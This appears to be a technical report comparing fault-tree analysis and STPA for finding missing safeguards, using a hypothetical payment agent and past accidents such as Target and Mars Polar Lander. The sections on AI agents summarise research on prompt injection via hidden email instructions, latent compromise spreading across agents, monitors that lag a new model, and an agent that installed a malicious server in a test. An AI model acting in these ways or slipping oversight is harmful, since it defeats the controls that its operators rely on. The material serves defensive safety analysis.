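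On an earlier model, the Therac-20, hardware blocked unsafe settings. Its software had related faults, but they injured nobody. AECL left some of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In its later analysis, AECL called for ten hardware changes, the most important of which were safeguards that didn't depend on the computer.

The wholesaler could also discover without any probabilities that human approval and monitoring rely on the same summary. If the analyst writes "the summary hides the error" under both, one of the cut sets contains only a misread total and a bad summary, and those two causes are enough to defeat what looked like two separate checks.

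This works only if the event has the same name in both places. If the accounts staff call the summary an "invoice preview" and the product team call it "monitor input", the analyst will count one failure as two. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about this mistake, which must be easy to make when each section of a catalogue has its own owner and vocabulary. Asking every owner where their information comes from would help.

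### Trees for AI agents

Several works from 2026 apply parts of the method to AI agents. *MATRA* (2026) explains how to build attack trees for these agents, using the agent OpenClaw as a case study. The analyst starts from a harmful outcome, works down to specific entry points such as a support email with hidden instructions, and notes the existing controls along the way. These steps make up most of a gap check. Software can also draft the trees, as *ThreatForest* (2026) does with one AI agent per threat.

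*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to a fault tree. It uses AND and OR to describe how a hidden compromise could lead to destruction across many agents, but gives no probabilities. Six conditions are common to every route, so reliably blocking any one of them would prevent the large-scale outcome. For instance, an external gate could refuse to authorise the action, or the organisation could keep protected offline backups. If the organisation can't reliably block any of the six, it has to block a combination of other conditions. The paper calls a set of conditions to block a "cut set", while NASA's handbook calls it a "path set".

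*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses fault trees, with a hand-written formula for the failure of three agents whose answers go to a majority vote. The formula includes a beta factor for shared causes of failure, such as the same prompt or source of evidence. Extra agents can't make the system more reliable than the software that counts the votes. The paper treats the beta factor as a value to vary and doesn't claim to know the true one, which seems right for now. Nobody seems to have published a complete fault tree of a working agent yet, with failure rates that an engineer could defend.

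### What a tree can leave out

A fault tree covers one top event, and only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. The wholesaler's tree covers a single wrong payment. A run of more than 80 would need its own tree, and so would the bakery being unable to pay its staff. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts define the top event incorrectly "a surprising number of times", in some cases because they never checked it with the person who had to make the decision.

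They also advise comparing the finished tree with records of real failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a type of failure that this comparison might reveal, and that few analysts would think of without such records. In 45% of the failures in one hand-made collection, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

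Improvised actions are a particular problem for fault trees. NASA's handbook recommends leaving out "errors of commission", in which a person does something unforeseen, because a list of them would be almost endless. AI agents also do unforeseen things. In Gore's test, for example, one installed a malicious server in a different program.

Timing is also hard to represent in a fault tree. To find the 100 minutes, the analyst would start with "the agent makes more than 80 wrong payments" and ask why it was still running after 20 minutes. That question leads to the three time limits, which is an advantage over a crosswalk. But AND and OR gates combine events that either happen or don't, so they can't add up minutes. All three owners may have met their limits, in which case there is no failure to put in the tree unless the analyst does the sum separately. Some special gates account for the order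 of events, but they don't help here because the events happen in the right order.

Ordinary fault trees can't contain loops either. When two systems depend on each other, the handbook advises cutting the loop by including only the internal failures of each. At the wholesaler, the engineers and the accounts staff each relied on the other to check a supplier's new account number. An analyst who cut that loop would look for a failure inside each team and find none. NASA's handbook describes a special gate that can represent loops, but the analyst has to notice the loop first. An analyst using STPA is more likely to notice it, because the method begins with drawing the commands and feedback that pass between the teams.

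## How does STPA reveal missing safeguards?

STPA starts from the idea that a system can do harm even when every part of it works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company in Washington state that installed an anti-theft device in its cars. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry and turned off the engines, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, which disabled the cars. The ferry system came to a standstill until somebody found enough tow trucks.

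An engineer looking for a broken part would have found none in the cars or on the ferry. Nancy Leveson, who also co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something has to keep the system within limits, and needs suitable commands and accurate information to do it. STPA is a search for places where the commands or the information would fall short. It has four steps:

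1. Name the losses, and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who commands whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would cause a hazard.
4. Work out how each of those situations could come about.

Steps 1 and 3 also produce safety constraints, which are conditions the system must meet. The analyst checks a catalogue for gaps by searching it for each constraint.

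### Losses and hazards

The analyst begins by asking who has something to lose. Leveson and Thomas count any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so the wholesaler's list of losses can include the bakery being unable to pay its staff, as well as the firm's own limit of 80 wrong payments.

The next step is to list the hazards. For the wholesaler, the main one is still that the agent is sending wrong payments and nobody has stopped it. Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should describe the whole system, not a component. "The monitor fails" is a cause, and an analyst who listed it as a hazard might never consider cases where the monitor works and the payments go out anyway. They also say a hazard shouldn't include the word "unsafe", because the analysis is meant to define it, and that a list of more than about ten hazards probably needs merging.

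The analyst then turns each hazard round to get a constraint. The simplest version is that the agent must not send wrong payments, but no firm could guarantee that. Leveson and Thomas also allow constraints that begin with "if", for what must happen once the hazard has occurred. The firm can bear 80 wrong payments and the agent makes 4 a minute, so the constraint is:

**If a fault begins, no payment may leave more than 20 minutes later.**

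A fault here is anything that makes the agent pay wrongly, and it begins with the first wrong payment. The constraint requires stopping correct payments too, because the firm may not yet know which ones are correct. It doesn't specify how to stop them, so the firm could cancel the agent's credentials, suspend the agent automatically, or ask the bank to hold all payments. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution this early, since the first idea may not be the best one.

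The bakery needs its own constraint. A single wrong payment could ruin it, so a 20-minute limit is little help. Its constraint might require the firm to tell any supplier whose payment was misdirected, and pay it again, within a day.

### The control diagram

In the second step, the analyst draws a box for each controller, meaning a person, team or program that gives commands, with the more senior ones higher up. Down arrows are commands, which STPA calls control actions, and up arrows are feedback. Each controller has a *process model*, which is its beliefs about what it controls. A wrong belief can cause an accident without any equipment failing, for example if the cybersecurity team thinks the agent has already stopped.

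The wholesaler's diagram, drawn strictly from its standard and the story so far, contains this:

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity team | None | Alerts |
| Product team | None | Data on payments |
| IT department's system | Issue a credential | The agent's requests for credentials |
| Accounts staff | Approve or refuse a large payment | The payment, and the supplier register |
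| Software engineers | Change the register or the list of tools | Suppliers' letters |
| Release manager | Release a new version of the agent | Test results |
| Agent | Pay a supplier | Invoices, orders, the register |

In the first row, the cybersecurity team learns that something is wrong, but the standard gives it no command for stopping the agent. Leveson and Thomas list this kind of gap among the flaws that drawing a diagram can make "painfully obvious".

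The diagram also helps with the circular duty to check account numbers, which an ordinary fault tree can't represent. For each duty, the analyst asks what the controller needs to know and where that information comes from. At the wholesaler, both teams get all their information about a new account number from the same letter, so the diagram is missing an arrow from the real supplier.

STPA's results can depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. If another analyst drew the wholesaler as a single box that controls the agent, "the wholesaler stops the agent" would be one arrow, and the diagram would not show the gap between the cybersecurity team and the IT department.

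Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to start with a rough diagram and add detail. They also argue that confusing a command with feedback usually does little harm, because the fourth step also covers missing and late feedback. That argument is reasonable for a mislabelled arrow, but it doesn't address a missing box. For a catalogue, a natural minimum is one box for each section's owner and one for each outside party, such as the bank. Two people could also draw the diagram separately and compare their versions before continuing.

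### Revoking the agent's credentials

Suppose the wholesaler lets the cybersecurity team issue a new command, "revoke the agent's credentials". The command cancels the credential the agent is using and blocks new ones. Only blocking new ones could leave the agent running for another hour.

The third step is to ask how this command could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action:

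| Type | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The team doesn't revoke the credentials while the agent is making wrong payments. | The team must revoke them whenever the agent is making wrong payments. |
| Harmful when it comes | The team revokes them halfway through a batch, before the agent has recorded the payments it has sent. | A revocation must never leave a payment unrecorded. |
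| Mistimed | The team revokes them more than 20 minutes after the fault begins. | The revocation must take effect within 20 minutes. |
| Wrong duration | The team restores them before anyone has fixed the fault. | The revocation must last until somebody has confirmed the repair. |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose the agent updates the firm's ledger in batches, once every 200 payments. If the team revokes the credentials halfway through a batch, 100 payments have gone out but aren't in the ledger. When the team restores the credentials, the agent pays whatever the ledger lists as unpaid, so it sends those 100 payments again. The safeguard would then have caused a loss greater than the firm can bear, and this could happen after a false alarm, when the agent hadn't made a mistake.

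Waiting for the batch to finish would break the constraint in the third row, because a batch of 200 takes 50 minutes. The firm can satisfy both constraints by having the agent record each payment as it goes out. Someone who considered the two rows separately might have recommended waiting.

The third row applies even though the new command works instantly, because the standard still allows 40 minutes for the alert and the response.

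In the last row, a revocation can also last too long. If the agent can't work for a week and nobody pays suppliers by hand, the bakery is in trouble again. Some firms would treat "restore the credentials" as a separate command, so restoring them too soon would count as a mistimed command. Leveson and Thomas point out that the analyst finds the same problems either way.

Each example in the table includes the circumstances that make the command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas require this because a command that was unsafe in all circumstances would have no place in the design. They also require the analyst to state the actual circumstances, not the controller's beliefs about them. "The team restores the credentials because it thinks the fault is fixed" mixes up the unsafe command with one of its causes, and could lead the analyst to overlook other causes, such as somebody restoring the credentials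 by accident.

Analysts also list an unsafe command even if another safeguard should catch it. STPA requires each controller to behave safely on its own, because the backup may not work. A fault-tree analyst, by contrast, may count two safeguards together and conclude that both would have to fail for harm to occur.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete". This is plausible, since a command can hardly go wrong except by being absent, harmful, mistimed or the wrong length. But the analyst still has to think of the circumstances, and somebody who didn't know how the ledger worked wouldn't think of a half-finished batch from the four types alone, so the people who run the system have to be involved.

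### How the command could come too late

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe command could arise or how a good command could have no effect. Analysts used to do this by asking "why?" at each point in the diagram. Some complained that this felt ad hoc compared with the third step, and a reviewer could not easily tell what the analyst had left out.

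Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure. Every unsafe command gets four classes of scenario, each with the trouble in a different part of the loop. Here they are for a revocation that comes too late:

| Where the trouble is | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The alert arrives in time, but the team acts late. | Only a manager may revoke credentials, and the manager is on a plane. |
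| Feedback | The fault has begun, but the team doesn't hear of it in time. | The monitor relies on a log that has lost some entries. |
| Path of the command | The team acts in time, but the command arrives late. | The request goes to the IT department as a ticket and waits in a queue. |
| Controlled process | The command arrives in time, but payments keep leaving. | The agent has already scheduled the afternoon's payments with the bank. |

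Each command gets a grid of 16 boxes, one for each combination of the four types of unsafe command and the four classes of scenario. Thomas also asks for causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. An empty box is easy to see, so a reviewer can ask whether the analyst ruled out that case or forgot it. Gaps are harder to spot in a box that has an entry, because it may list one cause and omit three others.

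In the last row of the table, nothing has failed. The team was quick, the IT system worked, and the bank carried out the instructions it had accepted. The firm would also need a way to cancel payments already waiting at the bank. An analyst who had stopped at "revoke the credentials in time" would have missed this safeguard.

Thomas illustrates the procedure with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its software switched off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The landing sensors in its legs responded to vibration, so when the legs shook as they unfolded during the descent, the software registered a touchdown.

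The relevant class is feedback, because the lander is in the air but the signal indicates that it is on the ground. The analyst supposes that the sensors are working and asks what would make them give that signal. The answer is vibration, so the analyst asks the engineers what could make the legs vibrate in mid-air, and somebody mentions the legs unfolding. The example is persuasive, though it is easier to ask the right question when one already knows why the spacecraft crashed.

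According to Thomas, in every project that used it, the procedure found critical scenarios that people had overlooked, including dangerous flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. This is the inventor's own account, and many of the projects were theses at MIT, where Thomas works. The slides don't give the number of scenarios or describe who had looked for them before. They also list drawbacks: the procedure has more rules, takes longer to teach, and might take longer to carry out.

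### The size of the output, and the lack of probabilities

The wholesaler's diagram has about six main commands, including the new one. At 16 boxes each, that makes about 96 boxes for one agent in one office, and some boxes will hold several scenarios. A small firm might not have enough staff to review them all.

The analyst can reduce the work by following only the unsafe commands that lead to the worst losses. Every scenario traces back to a command, a hazard and a loss, so the analyst can easily set aside scenarios that lead only to minor losses. This saves time in the later steps but not in the second step, because the analyst can't tell which commands matter until the diagram is done.

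STPA also gives no probabilities, so the table doesn't show whether the scenario with the manager on a plane is more likely than the one with the scheduled payments. Leveson and Thomas defend this, arguing that nobody can know the probabilities before the design exists and that old records are a poor guide to a new system. They have also seen projects dismiss reasonable scenarios as marginal. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected a certain malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, though two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

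These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, and the Therac-25 is another. But a firm that can afford only two of ten repairs this year still has to choose which to make. Ranking the scenarios by loss helps, though it treats a once-a-century event the same as a weekly one if each would cause the same loss. Where the firm has measured something, such as how often approvers miss a wrong total, it could use a fault tree for that part and STPA for the rest.

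### Searching the six sections

The gap check itself is the simplest part. The analyst takes a constraint and looks for it in the catalogue, asking of each section whether full compliance would guarantee it. For the constraint that no payment may leave more than 20 minutes after a fault begins, the search goes like this:

| Section | Would compliance guarantee the constraint? |
|---|---|
| Access | No. A credential can last 60 minutes, and the agent can get another. |
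| Tool permissions | No. They limit whom the agent can pay, not how long it can go on paying. |
| Human approval | No. Most payments are too small to need approval. |
| Monitoring | No. An alert doesn't stop a payment. |
| Incident response | No. The team has 30 minutes, and doesn't have to stop the agent. |
| Change management | No. A fault can begin without any change to the agent. |

The constraint might still follow from several sections together, so the analyst also has to check combinations. The only promising combination is monitoring, incident response and access, which add up to 100 minutes even if the team blocks new credentials. The constraint therefore doesn't follow from any section of the standard or any combination of them.

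The auditor's crosswalk had a row for almost the same hazard, and that row had more ticks than any other. Three controls were ticked because they are clearly related to the hazard, which is all a judge filling in a crosswalk checks, whereas an STPA analyst asks whether the hazard could still occur if everyone complied with the controls.

The standard doesn't cover the other constraints either. It doesn't require anybody to revoke credentials, keep the ledger accurate when the agent stops suddenly, or confirm a repair before the agent restarts. The last would probably be the easiest to add, since the release manager already has to test changes.

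To repair the gap, the firm would divide the main constraint into duties for particular controllers, as Leveson and Thomas do for an aircraft's brakes. The product team might have to raise the alert within 5 minutes, the cybersecurity team might have to revoke the credentials within another 10, and the IT department might have to make the revocation take effect within 5 more. The firm could split the 20 minutes differently. It should keep the total in the standard as a requirement with its own owner, because otherwise a team could relax its limit for a good reason of its own without anyone rechecking the total.

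As with a crosswalk, the analyst can also work backwards and look for controls that serve none of the constraints. Before reporting a gap, the analyst should search any other standards the firm follows.

### AI companies' own agents

Several researchers have tried STPA on AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a research agent used inside an AI company that might leak the company's confidential code. The scenario comes from an earlier sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

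Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then took one hazard through all four steps of STPA. The diagram included developers, human auditors, AI monitors and the software that connects them. Mylius followed up four of the many unsafe commands that emerged, choosing them for variety rather than importance.

The causes were a mix of technical faults, human error, everyday operations and the way the company was organised. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards.

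The conclusion is reasonable, but the study doesn't show how much STPA adds. Nobody spent the same time analysing the same agent with another method, and the safety-case sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found similar things. The agent was also hypothetical, so nobody could check the scenarios against what happens in a real company.

Mylius recommends a pilot that would supply some of the missing evidence. One or two people at an AI company would spend a few weeks learning the method, apply it to a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list of hazards, and track the cost. Mylius cites Google's small pilot on the reliability of its services as a sign that the cost can be modest.

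*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts intended to make the fourth step easier for people working with AI. Each prompt connects a feature of AI systems to a way of losing control. For example, an AI system may process information much faster than the people in charge of it, or an organisation may come to depend on it so heavily that nobody wants to switch it off. The second prompt might lead the wholesaler to ask whether the cybersecurity team would hesitate to revoke the credentials on the last day of the month, when hundreds of suppliers are waiting to be paid.

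The table comes in two versions. One runs from effects to causes, for people trying to make a particular system safe. The other runs from causes to effects, which may be more useful to regulators.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrated the prompts on one example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They didn't compare the prompts with any other method, and they note that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. They covered only a single loop in which people control a process that contains an AI system, leaving out interactions between separate systems and most of the management above the controller. Hand-off gaps arise between controllers, so the prompts could help each of the wholesaler's teams with its own duties but would be less likely to reveal the missing 20-minute limit.

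### From constraints to rules in software

A written constraint is only useful if somebody follows it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning constraints into rules that software enforces each time an agent tries to use a tool.

One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague an explanation that reveals what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and email tools both work as intended.

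Doshi and colleagues use a loose version of STPA without a control diagram. They start with what each person values, such as privacy, define the corresponding loss, and look for behaviour that would cause it. They derive two requirements: emails must not reveal private information unless the user agrees, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees when an event changes.

They then make the requirements precise enough for a computer. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "private", and each tool carries a label for what it can do, such as writing to the outside world. The software checks the labels before every use of a tool, and the agent can't get round it. There are four kinds of rule:

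- some combinations are forbidden, such as private data going into an email
- some are compulsory, such as an email to each person attending after an event changes
- some go ahead without asking anyone
- some need the user's confirmation

The wholesaler could make it mandatory to suspend the agent after every alert, as long as the suspension also covered payments waiting at the bank.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences in which private data leaked. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell people about it.

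This check was done on a model of the agent rather than an actual agent, and the software to enforce the rules was still future work. The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. If the calendar labels the appointment "public", the rules will let it through. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that agents using tools from an open market would need some way to know which labels to trust.

### When safeguards fall behind the model

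*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a gap check on real documents. It examines an AI agent that writes code inside a frontier AI company. The company is a composite based on what developers have published and on legal requirements, so the findings don't describe any one developer.

They list eight hazards and concentrate on H-4, in which the safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. This can happen overnight, when a company switches to a new model but keeps the monitors it tuned for the old one. Each safeguard is still there and still works as designed. The wholesaler's £10,000 threshold went out of date in the same way.

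Carlucci and colleagues turn H-4 into three constraints. The safeguards must always match the model. If they don't, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict what the model can do. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and keep it halted until somebody has checked the safeguards against what the model can do. An analyst could search the wholesaler's standard for these constraints as well. Its change management section requires staff to test and record a new version of the agent, but doesn't require anyone to check whether the other five sections still suit that version.

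Another hazard, H-6, is that the agent works faster than the people overseeing it can detect a problem and step in. This is the wholesaler's problem in general form, but the wording of the constraint needs work. Carlucci and colleagues require the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". A delay is a length of time and a velocity is a rate, so an auditor couldn't compare them. The missing ingredient is the amount of damage the company can bear:

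delay in oversight × harmful actions per minute ≤ harmful actions the company can bear

For the wholesaler, this is again the 20-minute limit. An AI company would find the last figure much harder to choose, because one bad change to its code might matter more than a thousand others.

The published material suggests that human review can come long after an agent does something suspicious. Where developers give a figure, a person looks at the case about 30 minutes after the agent has finished, and some agents work on a task for hours or a whole day. Companies also block some risky actions as they happen, which matters more for the fastest kinds of damage.

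For the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft scenarios from a diagram with only three controllers. It produced about 250, far too many to use, so a second copy of the model grouped them into roughly 30 general types. One type is a command that interrupts a job and leaves it in disorder, like the wholesaler's half-finished batch. Another is a credential that keeps working after somebody has changed the permissions. Grouping made the list readable, but summarizing can lose details, and they advise treating the list as a set of candidates.

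They also acknowledge other limits. Different analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. They give no likelihoods and don't rank the hazards, because the necessary data isn't public. Nobody has checked the findings against a company's internal records, so the hazards are possibilities that a developer would need to investigate.

Their firmest results concern who is responsible for what, because anyone can check those against the published documents. Using a related method for early designs, Carlucci and colleagues went through the developers' safety frameworks and the relevant law, looking for the controller behind each command. Four duties had no named owner:

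- keeping the rules on the model's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks from using the model internally, and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires
- pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents name someone who can authorise a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit is complete, but no one who can withdraw that permission. Carlucci and colleagues don't conclude that the roles are unfilled, since a company may have assigned them without saying so publicly. An outsider can't tell whether it has, and an employee with only the published framework wouldn't know whom to call.

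## What do past accidents and breaches show?

Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies publish. Accident investigators can usually read internal documents and question staff, so they are more likely to find out who was meant to deal with a hazard and who assumed that somebody else had dealt with it.

### Target

In November 2013, thieves broke into the computer network of Target, a large American retailer. They stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. Stevens and colleagues point out that auditors had certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS, the payment card standard, two months before the breach.

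The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) goes through the attack step by step. It draws on press reports and published expert analyses and was written before Target finished its own investigation, so parts of the account are educated guesses.

The thieves apparently started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. They sent the firm infected emails and stole the login it used to bill Target. They first entered Target's network on 12 November. By 30 November they had installed software on most of Target's tills to copy card details as customers paid.

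PCI DSS required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to a payment network. A former Target manager said the company rarely required this of small contractors. That probably didn't break the standard, because the billing system wasn't part of the payment network. Target's annual report described the assessor's approval as covering "the portion of our network that handles payment card information".

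This is the kind of assumption that no section of the wholesaler's standard guaranteed. Strong security on the payment network is enough only if nobody can reach that network from the billing system. A former member of Target's security team thought the two were probably not fully isolated. If so, the fault could lie with the standard for its narrow scope, or with the assessor for treating two connected systems as separate. The Senate staff couldn't establish the thieves' route, so their account doesn't show which was at fault.

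Other parts of the story look more like failures to follow the rules:

| What went wrong | Limit of the standard, or failure to follow it? |
|---|---|
| A contractor could log in with only a password. | Probably a limit. The two-factor rule was for payment networks. |
| The thieves got from the billing system to the tills. | Unknown. |
| The thieves may have used a default account that came with Target's management software. | A failure, if it happened. The standard tells companies to change or remove default accounts. |
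| The thieves' software ran on the tills. | Possibly a failure. The standard requires companies to check critical files for changes. |
| Staff didn't act on alerts. | A failure to use a safeguard that was working. |

The alerts were Target's best chance to stop the theft. On 30 November, the thieves installed a second kind of software to carry the stolen data out of the network. Target's detection system, made by FireEye, sent an urgent alert, then sent more when the thieves updated their software over the next few days. The first data left on 2 December, so staff had about two days to prevent the theft entirely. They did nothing until the Justice Department contacted Target on 12 December.

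FireEye's system could also have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had not allowed it to, possibly because of the risk of false alarms. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff accept that it might have looked like a false alarm if the system produced many of them. The wholesaler would likewise have to decide whether an alert should suspend its agent without waiting for a person.

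The "kill chain" in the committee's title is a method that researchers at Lockheed Martin, a defence company, introduced in 2011. It divides an attack into seven steps, from researching the victim to removing the data. The attacker has to complete every step, so the defender needs to block only one. In a fault tree, the seven steps would be causes joined by an AND gate.

Somebody could have drawn that fault tree before the breach, with card details leaving the network as the top event and an outsider reaching the tills through another system as one of the causes. A crosswalk would have helped less because it would have matched "stolen password" to the two-factor rule, which was correct for the payment network but irrelevant to the contractor.

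Neither method would have made anyone read the alerts. The Target case is therefore weaker evidence against the standard than the short gap between certification and breach suggests. The September certificate covered Target's compliance only at that time, and much of what went wrong in November may have been Target's failure to do what it had agreed to do.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting on 3 December 1999, as planned, just before it entered the Martian atmosphere. NASA never heard from it again. Because the lander sent no data during its descent, only a probable cause can be identified. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board had "little doubt" that the software had shut down the engines too early.

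Thomas uses this crash to teach analysts to ask what could make a landing sensor give a false signal. The investigation board found that the engineers had already written a requirement that would have dealt with false signals, but did not carry it over from one document to the next.

The lander had a touchdown sensor in each of its three legs. Under the requirements for the whole spacecraft, the software had to read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere so that the processor's workload would stay constant. The software was not allowed to use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that the engineers later changed to 40 metres. The more detailed software requirements included all of this except the restriction on using the readings.

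JPL's board worked out what probably happened next:

1. The legs unfolded, and the jolt made at least one sensor signal a touchdown for a few hundredths of a second. The software got two positive readings in a row and recorded a touchdown.
2. About a minute later, the lander reached 40 metres. The software checked for broken sensors by looking for any that were signalling a touchdown in mid-air. The false signal had long since stopped, so the sensor passed.
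3. The software still had its record of a touchdown, from a sensor that it now considered healthy. It shut down the engines.

The lander was falling at about 13 metres a second at that point, and would have hit the ground at about 20.

Tests suggest that this was likely to happen. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings, and the signals in tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The investigators also unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a chamber that imitated Martian conditions. Both times, at least one leg gave a signal long enough to shut down the engines on its own.

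### Who knew about the false signals?

When the mechanical engineers tested the legs on 16 June 1997, the sensors gave false signals. The software team reviewed its code two weeks later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there, and nobody at the review knew about the signals.

The systems engineers, whose job was to connect the two groups, may not have heard about the test in time. The board suggests that even if they had, they might have thought the problem was solved, since the requirements for the whole spacecraft included an instruction for the software to ignore early readings. That would have been reasonable, but they would have had to check the software requirements to discover that the instruction was missing there.

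The sentence also left out its purpose, which was to protect the lander from broken sensors and false signals. Someone shortening the document could easily have taken it for a detail about timing. In STPA, each constraint traces to a hazard, and that link would have made the sentence harder to drop by accident.

Testing didn't catch the mistake because the testers worked from the software requirements, which no longer included the relevant one. They did test a sensor that was permanently stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design.

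A full test of the legs in June 1998 might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring, pushed up on the footpads and saw the right signal, but didn't unfold the legs again. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* (2000), a separate review, also identified the missing requirement and the failure to repeat the test.

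### A fault tree that found the hazard

JPL had one more chance to catch the problem after it lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. It responded to the loss by asking more than 50 senior experts to draw a fault tree for the lander's descent, and their tree included a touchdown signal that came too early. When the experts asked what protected the lander from this, its builder, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The experts had no concerns after hearing this, and they issued their final report two days before the landing.

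This case is evidence against relying on a better diagram to find the gaps. The experts used the right method and listed the right cause, but they went wrong in the next step, which is to write down the control that addresses each cause. The description they had of the control didn't match the software.

Lockheed Martin eventually found the fault by luck. While testing the next lander, an engineer pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, noticed the mistake, and let go. The software still shut down the engines when the simulated lander got low enough. A single line of code that cleared the old touchdown record fixed the fault. This kind of test takes minutes, and the experts could have used the fault tree to choose which one to run.

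The easiest way to find the missing sentence would have been a control-to-control crosswalk between the two sets of requirements. The board drew one for its report, and the gap is obvious in it. The comparison has to be detailed, though, because the missing sentence was the end of a requirement whose beginning had survived. Somebody who compared whole requirements would have marked that one as a match. They would have seen the difference only by comparing sentence by sentence, or by asking whether the two requirements were equal rather than merely related.

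### Hazards that fall between documents

The Boeing 737 MAX is a larger example of a safeguard split across documents. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight-control function called MCAS, acting on a false reading from one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. Separate groups received fragments of information about it, so its effects were hard to recognise. A control diagram with one box for MCAS would at least have shown its sensor, its commands and the pilots' response together.

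Car makers dealt with a different gap by adding a second safety standard. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. But a driver-assistance system can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example if low sun prevents a camera from picking out a pedestrian. A company that applied ISO 26262 thoroughly could still miss this hazard. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

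The same boundary matters for AI agents. If the wholesaler's agent misreads a new invoice layout, it is hard to say that anything has malfunctioned.

### RAF Nimrod XV230

The hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was already on a list of hazards. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees. The compartment where this happened had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew couldn't get to it.

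Since September 2002, regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case to identify, assess and reduce hazards that could cause a catastrophe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe.

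All three organisations then had a chance to notice:

- BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004. It gave the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards were still open.
- The project team didn't read the reports carefully before it signed them off. It later went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. It had never clarified what its role was.

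The independent adviser was probably the most harmful of the three, in a sense, because its signature made the other two look as if they had been checked. The project team could believe that one specialist firm had done the analysis and another had reviewed it. Similarly, the engineers and the accounts staff at the wholesaler each relied on the other to check an account number.

Everyone believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes an organisation with so many safety committees that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what.

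### How H73 became tolerable

The leader of the project team told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought the grade should have been higher, and that a higher grade would have led to further action. As with the Therac-25, a catastrophic hazard went unfixed because its estimated probability was low.

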